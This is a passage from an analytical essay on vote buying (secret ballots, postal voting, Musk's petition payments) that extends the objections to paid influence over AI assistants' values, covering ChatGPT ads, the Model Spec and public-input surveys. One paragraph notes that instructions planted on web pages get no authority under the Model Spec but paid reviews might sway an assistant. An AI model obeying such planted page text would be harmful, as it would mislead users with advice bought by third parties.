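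In a separate paper on land prices, Baland and Robinson estimate that political benefits made up 25 per cent of the value of Chilean land before 1958. If that is right, people who bought an estate were paying partly for its workers' votes. Something similar could happen in any legal vote market where sellers may reveal how they voted. The tenant might not get the $30, because her landlord could demand her vote as a condition of her lease and sell it himself.

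The secret ballot did not end payments to voters in New York. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, studied the state's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and election stories in its newspapers. After the state adopted the secret ballot around 1890, the papers carried fewer reports of people selling their votes and more of people being paid to stay at home. Newspaper stories are an uncertain guide, since many papers of the time supported a party and reporters may have started looking for something new. But the change is plausible, because a party worker outside a polling station can easily see who hasn't come but not how anyone votes.

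Morgan and Vardy's *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. When voting is open, paying people to abstain is never a buyer's best strategy. When it is secret, buyers pay lukewarm supporters to turn out and lukewarm opponents to stay home. More people then act against their own preferences than under open voting. This is probably because keeping an opponent at home changes the margin by only half as much as switching her vote, so a buyer has to pay more people to get the same margin.

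This result is theoretical and leaves out landlords who can threaten voters instead of paying them. It still suggests that a country with a secret ballot needs a law against paying people not to vote, which 52 U.S.C. 10307(c) does not mention. Compulsory voting should also help, since opposing voters who stayed home would risk a fine. Gans-Morse and colleagues include compulsory voting among the conditions that change which kinds of payment a party prefers.

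The economist Jac Heckelman writes that the secret ballot eliminated direct vote buying but gave incumbents an electoral advantage. "Eliminated" is too strong, since many people in countries with secret ballots still receive offers for their votes. The advantage to incumbents is plausible, though, because Vicente found something similar in São Tomé, where a campaign against vote buying seems to have hurt the challenger.

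### Postal ballots and photographs

As Mill warned, secrecy breaks down when people vote at home. A buyer can fill in the ballot for the seller, according to the Independent Institute's *Vote Selling and Voter Behavior*. Another post on the same blog, *Should You Be Able to Sell Your Vote?*, concludes that the growth of absentee voting is moving the country towards selling offices to the highest bidder.

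That prediction has no evidence behind it. A buyer still has to visit each voter, and each visit creates a witness who could report him. But Dodge County shows that the danger is real where a few dozen votes can decide an election. Abolishing postal voting would shut out some people who are ill or far from home, so it makes sense to look for ways to restore secrecy. Estonia lets people who vote over the internet vote again and counts only their last vote, so a buyer who watches someone vote cannot know whether that vote will count.

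Voters can use their phones to photograph their marked ballots and prove to a buyer how they voted. In 2014 New Hampshire banned voters from sharing such photographs, with fines of up to $1,000. Several voters challenged the law, and in *Rideout v. Gardner* (2016) the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled that it violated the right to free speech. New Hampshire could not point to any case of vote buying that involved these photographs, and the judges thought the state could punish vote buying without restricting other voters' speech.

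The ruling protects a harmless form of political speech, but it treats a ballot photograph as the voter's own business. If every voter is free to share a photograph, a buyer can make one a condition of payment, and an employer can ask why somebody has none to show. The state's lack of evidence is also not very reassuring, since neither party to a vote sale wants to be caught. But the ban on ballot photographs would have done little to stop a buyer, because a seller willing to break the law against selling votes would probably send him a picture anyway. Letting voters exchange a spoiled ballot for a new one may work better, since a voter under pressure can then photograph one ballot and cast another.

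### Maloberti's argument about tradable votes

In *Markets in votes* (2019), the philosopher Nicolás Maloberti bases his case against vote markets on secrecy rather than on the power of the rich or the dignity of the vote. He argues that the ban on transferring votes helps keep voting strictly secret, by which he means that voters cannot credibly tell others how they voted. If they could, politicians and voters could make each other reliable promises, and clientelism would spread.

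Suppose Dodge County keeps voting secret but gives every resident a coupon that she can use to vote or sell to anyone. A commissioner's agent offers a tenant $30 for hers. If she sells, he knows where her vote will go. If she refuses a price that most of her neighbours have accepted, he can guess that she supports the other side. *Impartiality and democracy* reports the argument that voters cannot help revealing their preferences by how they respond to such offers.

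The commissioner can now reward a man who sold him a coupon cheaply with a job in the roads department, and punish a woman who refused to sell by delaying her permit. Under the present system he could try this too, but he would have to guess who had voted for him. Maloberti's objection therefore applies even if nobody has more than $100 to spend on votes, because the commissioner can use jobs and permits instead of money. It would also count against letting people give their votes away.

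A defender could propose that people sell their coupons only through an anonymous exchange run by the state. The agent would then never learn who had sold, and the tenant could ignore the exchange without anyone noticing. This answers much of the objection, but a seller would have to be unable to prove that she had sold, and the exchange would have to pay her in a way her landlord could not trace. Under Freiman's proposals, by contrast, voters who gave up their anonymity to sell, or who handed over the ballot in person, would give the commissioner the information that Maloberti wants to keep from him.

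### Paying people to turn out

The secret ballot does not hide who turns out, so only the law can stop a rich party from paying its lukewarm supporters to vote. But if the government paid everyone who voted, no party could choose whom to pay. *Pay the Voter* proposes a payment of perhaps $20, starting with local elections. In the 2020 election, 47 per cent of Americans with incomes below $10,000 voted, compared with nearly 85 per cent of those with incomes above $150,000. Twenty dollars is more than an hour's pay for a cashier on $15 an hour and eight minutes' pay for a lawyer on $150 an hour, so the scheme should attract more poor people than rich ones. Politicians would then have more reason to consider the interests of the poor.

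People could also collect the money for a blank ballot, so nobody would have to choose between candidates she knows nothing about. That would satisfy Brennan, and officials would not have to look at how anyone voted. The note suggests that campaigns would start informing the new voters and that any random votes would mostly cancel out. Shineman's study in San Francisco gives some support to the first claim, because the people she paid to vote learned more about the election.

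Cost is a bigger problem. In Oakland, California, 125,522 people voted in the 2022 election for mayor, so paying each of them $20 would have cost about $2.5 million. If the payment had raised turnout by a tenth, the total would have been about $2.76 million, or $220 for each of the 12,552 extra voters. Most of the money would go to people who would have voted anyway, and they tend to be better off than nonvoters. *Pay the Voter* treats this as the hardest objection and suggests paying people only the first three times they vote, with a smaller sum each time.

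The note also argues that the scheme would be legal. The federal provisions do not reach purely local elections, and the note reads them as covering only private payers, because other parts of the Voting Rights Act mention people acting "under color of law" (with official authority) and 10307(c) does not. The inference is reasonable, but a city that paid people to vote in a presidential election would be relying on an omission in a criminal statute. Even the local scheme might raise a problem under *Smilowitz*, since people who registered to collect $20 would stay on the roll for federal elections, but unlike the people in Bloomingburg, they would really live there.

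### Elon Musk's payments

In autumn 2024 Elon Musk, the billionaire backing Donald Trump for president, paid voters without asking them to vote. Votebeat (2024) reported that he offered people $47 for each swing-state voter they recruited to sign a petition supporting the First and Second Amendments, which protect free speech and the right to bear arms. Signers also got free admission to events. His committee, America PAC, later offered $100 in Pennsylvania, and on 19 October Musk promised $1 million to one signer every day until the election. Only registered voters in the swing states could take part.

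Musk was paying people to sign a petition, which is legal. But only registered voters qualified, so an unregistered person who wanted the money had to register first, and paying people to register is a federal crime. Pennsylvanians still had two days to register when he announced the prizes. If eighteen winners had been drawn at random from a million signers, each signature would have been worth $18 on average, about as much as the payment in *Pay the Voter*. Given the petition's subject, most signers were also likely to lean towards Trump, whereas a public scheme would pay supporters of every party.

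The Justice Department warned the committee that the payments might be illegal. Larry Krasner, Philadelphia's district attorney, sued to stop the prizes as an illegal lottery and a deceptive practice. The committee's lawyers replied that it had chosen the winners as paid spokespeople rather than picking them by chance. In the first court ruling on the payments, issued on 4 November, the day before the election, Judge Angelo Foglietta allowed them to continue. Krasner had not alleged vote buying, so the ruling did not decide whether the payments amounted to it.

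Musk went further in the election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court on 1 April 2025. America PAC offered registered voters $100 to sign a petition against "activist judges". Musk then posted that he would give two people $1 million each to thank them for voting, at an event open only to people who had voted. After critics pointed out that state law forbids giving people anything of value to get them to vote, he deleted the post and said that the event was for people who had signed the petition and that the two would be paid to act as its spokesmen.

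Wisconsin's attorney general, Josh Kaul, asked the courts to stop Musk's payments. A trial judge would not hear the case in time, an appeals court turned him down, and the state's Supreme Court declined to step in. Musk handed over the cheques in Green Bay on 30 March, and two days later the candidate he supported lost by about ten points. The federal ban on vote buying was little help because no federal office was on the ballot.

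The change of wording mattered much more in law than in practice. Under the original offer, people would have had to vote for a chance at the money. Under the revised one, they only had to be registered and sign, but the event still took place two days before the election and Musk used it to urge people to vote. A legislature could close this gap by forbidding any payment that depends on being registered, while still letting people pay for signatures from anyone, registered or not.

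In August 2025 Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, refused to dismiss Jacqueline McAferty's lawsuit over the 2024 prizes. McAferty, who had signed the petition in Arizona, said that Musk had misled signers into believing he would choose the winners at random, and that she had given her personal details on that understanding. Because her claim is about deception, a court could rule for her without deciding whether Musk had paid anyone to register.

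## Which objections apply to paying for influence over AI values

Laws against vote buying protect elections, but private companies also make decisions that affect millions of people who have no vote on them. They decide, for example, what an AI chat assistant recommends, which requests it refuses, and whose interests count when its instructions leave a choice open. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If a landlords' association could pay to have ChatGPT discourage tenants from contesting evictions, the tenant in Dodge County might lose more from that than from a neighbour selling a vote.

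Paid influence over AI values means paying to change how an AI system treats people other than the payer. A subscriber who pays for longer conversations is buying a service for himself. A shop that tells the AI model on its website to promote the shop's products affects other people, but they chose to visit the shop and would expect the same from a human salesman. Paid influence most resembles vote selling when the payment changes how an assistant treats the general public.

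### What advertisers can buy

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month. By the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries, together paying at a rate of $1 billion a year. The advertisements are labelled and separate from the answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence", meaning that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

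OpenAI sells the advertising space by auction. A separate AI model turns the conversation into search queries, which the system uses to find suitable advertisements and enter the best of them in the auction, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that pricing is close to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid. If two shoe companies bid $3 and $2 for a click and the higher bidder wins, it pays about $2, so it has little reason to bid less than the click is worth to it. The higher bidder can still lose if OpenAI thinks the other company's shoes would suit the user better.

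The shoe companies are bidding for ad space next to the answer. A developer could in principle auction the answer itself, letting a shoe company bid to have its shoes recommended and the landlords' association bid to influence the advice on evictions. That would be paid influence over AI values in the full sense, and OpenAI has promised not to allow it.

Someone who wants to change an assistant's answers without the developer's agreement can pay for web pages, because assistants that search the web rely on what they find there. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, gives the text of web pages no authority as instructions (OpenAI, 2025). An instruction on a page to recommend a hotel should therefore have no effect, but fifty paid reviews praising the hotel might still sway the answer. This is closer to a misleading advertising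 campaign than to a vote sale, since nobody with a say in the rules sells it.

It is uncertain how long OpenAI's limits will last. In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" and said that it sets users' incentives somewhat against the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI said that its test would keep advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. By August it was allowing some health and finance advertisements and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). AdExchanger reports that the company still bars advertisements from conversations about a user's own mental health but may allow them when someone is only learning about mental illness. The company also needs the money. NYU Stern's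 *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) cites internal documents projecting a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic has kept advertisements out of its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds its revenue targets around them. The changes to OpenAI's list of forbidden topics fit this prediction, but OpenAI has not changed its promise about answers and repeated it in late August. Anthropic also profits when people distrust its competitor's advertisements, and it has left itself room to revisit its own policy.

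### Who writes the rules

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI introduced the latest edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The edition is organised around five values, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the limits, businesses that build on its models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits set by both. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

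The public has had some say over AI values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between five and twenty prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. In a later post, OpenAI says participants also scored features that an answer might have, from −10 (avoid) to 10 (do), with the size of the number showing how much they cared. Unlike voters with a budget of vote credits, they could give every feature a 10.

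The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and it agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. Where it disagreed, the researchers drafted proposals for internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority.

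Anthropic had tried something similar in 2023. It had written the rules for its chatbot itself, and it acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role". For its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), it let about 1,000 Americans vote on possible rules or add their own. More recently, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, but they did not vote on any rules.

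None of these exercises gave anyone a binding vote. The Dodge County tenant's ballot counts as much as her landlord's, but as a ChatGPT user she can send feedback, hope that a researcher invites her to a survey, or use something else. The main difference from elections is that nobody holds an equal vote over AI values, so ordinary people may have nothing to sell.

### How far each objection carries over

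The objection from poverty applies only if somebody sells under pressure. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that people who want to avoid ads can pay for a higher tier or, on the free tier, accept fewer messages a day. Poorer users will therefore see more ads. So far they give up only some attention, but if advertisers could also pay to shape the answers, poorer users would get advice influenced by advertisers while richer users got independent advice.

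Altman replied to Anthropic that it sells "an expensive product to rich people" while ChatGPT is free to many more, as quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. This is the lost-option argument again. If there would be no free assistant without advertising, a ban on ads could hurt the people it was meant to protect. A government worried about them could pay for their access, just as it could help the tenant with her rent.

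The tyranny of wealth objection carries over more easily because it does not require ordinary people to sell anything. It applies wherever money can settle a matter that affects many people and only a few can afford to pay. One change to an assistant's default behaviour could reach everyone who uses it. If a sponsor bought such a change to ChatGPT for $10 million, it would pay about a cent for each weekly user. OpenAI does not currently sell such changes to advertisers, so the objection is a reason to keep its promise about answers and does not apply to advertisements in the margin.

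The price gap arises only where a decision is split among many holders, and a developer that decides alone has no small shares to sell.

The trust argument applies if developers hold power over other people. Mill contrasted the vote with ownership of a house, and a company's control over its own model resembles owning a house as long as everyone can avoid the model. But a landlord may use an AI assistant to choose between applicants, and an applicant who has never used one still cannot avoid its priorities.

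Developers have also made commitments that resemble a trustee's. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec stated that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, and forbade models to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI described a commitment never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. If OpenAI took money to slant ChatGPT's answers, it would break that commitment. But such a promise is weaker than a trust, because the company can withdraw it after giving notice, whereas an aunt who manages her nephew's inheritance cannot release herself from her duty to him.

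The degradation objection is the hardest to apply to AI values. People have had a long time to form a view of what a vote is for, but chat assistants are only a few years old, and there is no settled view of how to value their priorities. Altman once found the mixture of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", and his company now sells ads alongside AI in over 40 countries. Brennan and Jaworski could cite this as an example of how quickly such a feeling can change.

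A better version of the objection concerns what people can learn from an answer. Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions that he has trouble sleeping. If advertisers could influence the reply, he would not know whether the assistant recommended a remedy because it works or because someone had paid. He would then learn less even from unpaid recommendations, just as people learn less from honest ballots in a county where votes are for sale.

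Lippert-Rasmussen's objection applies to people who decide something together, like the three campers in Food. The users of an assistant do not decide anything together, so there is no vote for a payment to distort. Someone who shares his ideal of equal standing may object, more basically, that a few hundred employees set rules for a billion people. That inequality would exist whether or not the employees were paid.

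### The case for letting developers sell

Brennan and Jaworski's thesis seems to fit AI developers well. A company may make its assistant blunter or more cautious because its staff prefer it that way, so the thesis implies that it may also do so for a fee. The company built and owns the model, and a newspaper's owner doesn't need his readers' votes to change its editorial line.

Payment already shapes these products. In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions from businesses that build on the model outrank instructions from their users. OpenAI trusted that businesses that restricted their users too much would lose to competitors in "an open market". Anthropic, which earns its money from subscriptions and enterprise contracts, also has a reason to design Claude for the customers who pay most.

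Customers can also leave an AI company, whereas a resident of Dodge County who dislikes the commissioner has to move house or wait for the next election. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic ran advertisements that mocked the idea of a chatbot with advertisements. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports one estimate that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and another that its daily users rose by 11 per cent after the game.

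This is a good defence of public payments but a less convincing one of secret payments, since people cannot leave in protest at something they have not noticed. The download figures show only that many people tried Claude after a funny advertisement, and some of them may have kept using ChatGPT. A rental applicant whose landlord uses an assistant to choose between applicants is not the assistant's customer, so cannot leave in protest either.

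The thesis also does not support secret payments. If a developer has told its users that its AI's answers are independent, it would be wrong to slant them secretly as a favour to a friend, so it would also be wrong to do it for $10 million.

### A sponsor who pays the participants

The objections apply much more strongly once people have a real say. Suppose a developer asks 1,001 people to vote on how its assistant should reply when a tenant asks whether to contest an eviction. The assistant could either explain her legal defences or advise her to settle with her landlord, and the developer promises to adopt whichever option gets more votes. A property company then offers each participant $20 to let it fill in their ballot.

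The property company needs 501 forms, which would cost $10,020 at $20 each. If the other 1,000 participants are equally likely to choose either option, the chance that one form decides the result is about 2.5 per cent. A participant who would pay $50 to have option A adopted therefore expects to lose about $1.26 by selling her form, and she receives $20 for it. If the assistant has a billion users, the company would change the advice they all receive for about a thousandth of a cent per user.

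Nearly every objection to vote selling now applies. OpenAI's participants lived in countries as different as the Netherlands and Kenya, so $20 would tempt some much more than others. One rich buyer would control the result. The price gap is also present again.

The trust argument may be even stronger here than in an election, because each participant stands in for about a million users who never got a form and cannot outvote her. She may not owe them impartiality, however. OpenAI asked people to rank answers by their own preferences, and a developer that did the same would be asking her only to report her preferences honestly. If she sells her form, she fails to do even that, because the form records the sponsor's wishes.

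The objection from equal standing applies among the participants, because those who sell choose an option for a reason unrelated to how the assistant should treat tenants. It applies less clearly to everyone else. If the developer had drawn names at random from all its users, each would at least have had an equal chance of taking part, but OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. The degradation objection adds little unless one already thinks that a say in the rules should have no price.

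The case is weaker if the developer treats the result as advice, as OpenAI did, because the participants then have no power to sell. They would be selling false survey answers, and the wrong would be closer to fraud against the researchers. The sponsor would also get less for its money, because the staff could reject what the participants seemed to recommend.

A developer that wanted to give people a binding vote would need some of the protections used in elections. Participants who fill in forms at home are as exposed to buyers as the Dodge County voters with absentee ballots. Asking for written reasons, as OpenAI did, would not help much if the sponsor could have an AI model write 501 different explanations. The developer could let people change their answers in private until the last day, as Estonia does with online votes.

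### A sponsor who pays the developer

Suppose instead that there is no public vote and the property company pays the developer to adopt option B. Three of the grounds no longer apply. No participant sells because she needs $20. The developer might be under financial pressure, but a company that expects to lose billions is not vulnerable in the way a tenant facing eviction is. Nobody has voted on the assistant's behaviour, so no voter has wronged the others by taking money. The developer controls the whole decision, so there are no small shares to buy up cheaply.

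The price may still be too low because the developer does not bear the whole cost of the decision, unlike the single owner whom Dal Bó's buyer could not have afforded. If option B would cost tenants $50 million in lost deposits and homes but cost the developer only $2 million in lost subscriptions, the developer would profit from any offer above $2 million.

The objection from concentrated wealth is stronger here because the sponsor has only one seller to persuade. The trust argument applies if the developer holds its power for the people the assistant affects, or has told them that it does. A tenant can also complain that an assistant she relied on for advice was working for her landlord, especially if the payment was secret. Disclosing under each answer that a property company had paid for the advice would remove most of the deception, and many tenants would then look elsewhere. But disclosure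 would not help a tenant whose landlord asked the assistant how to answer her complaint.
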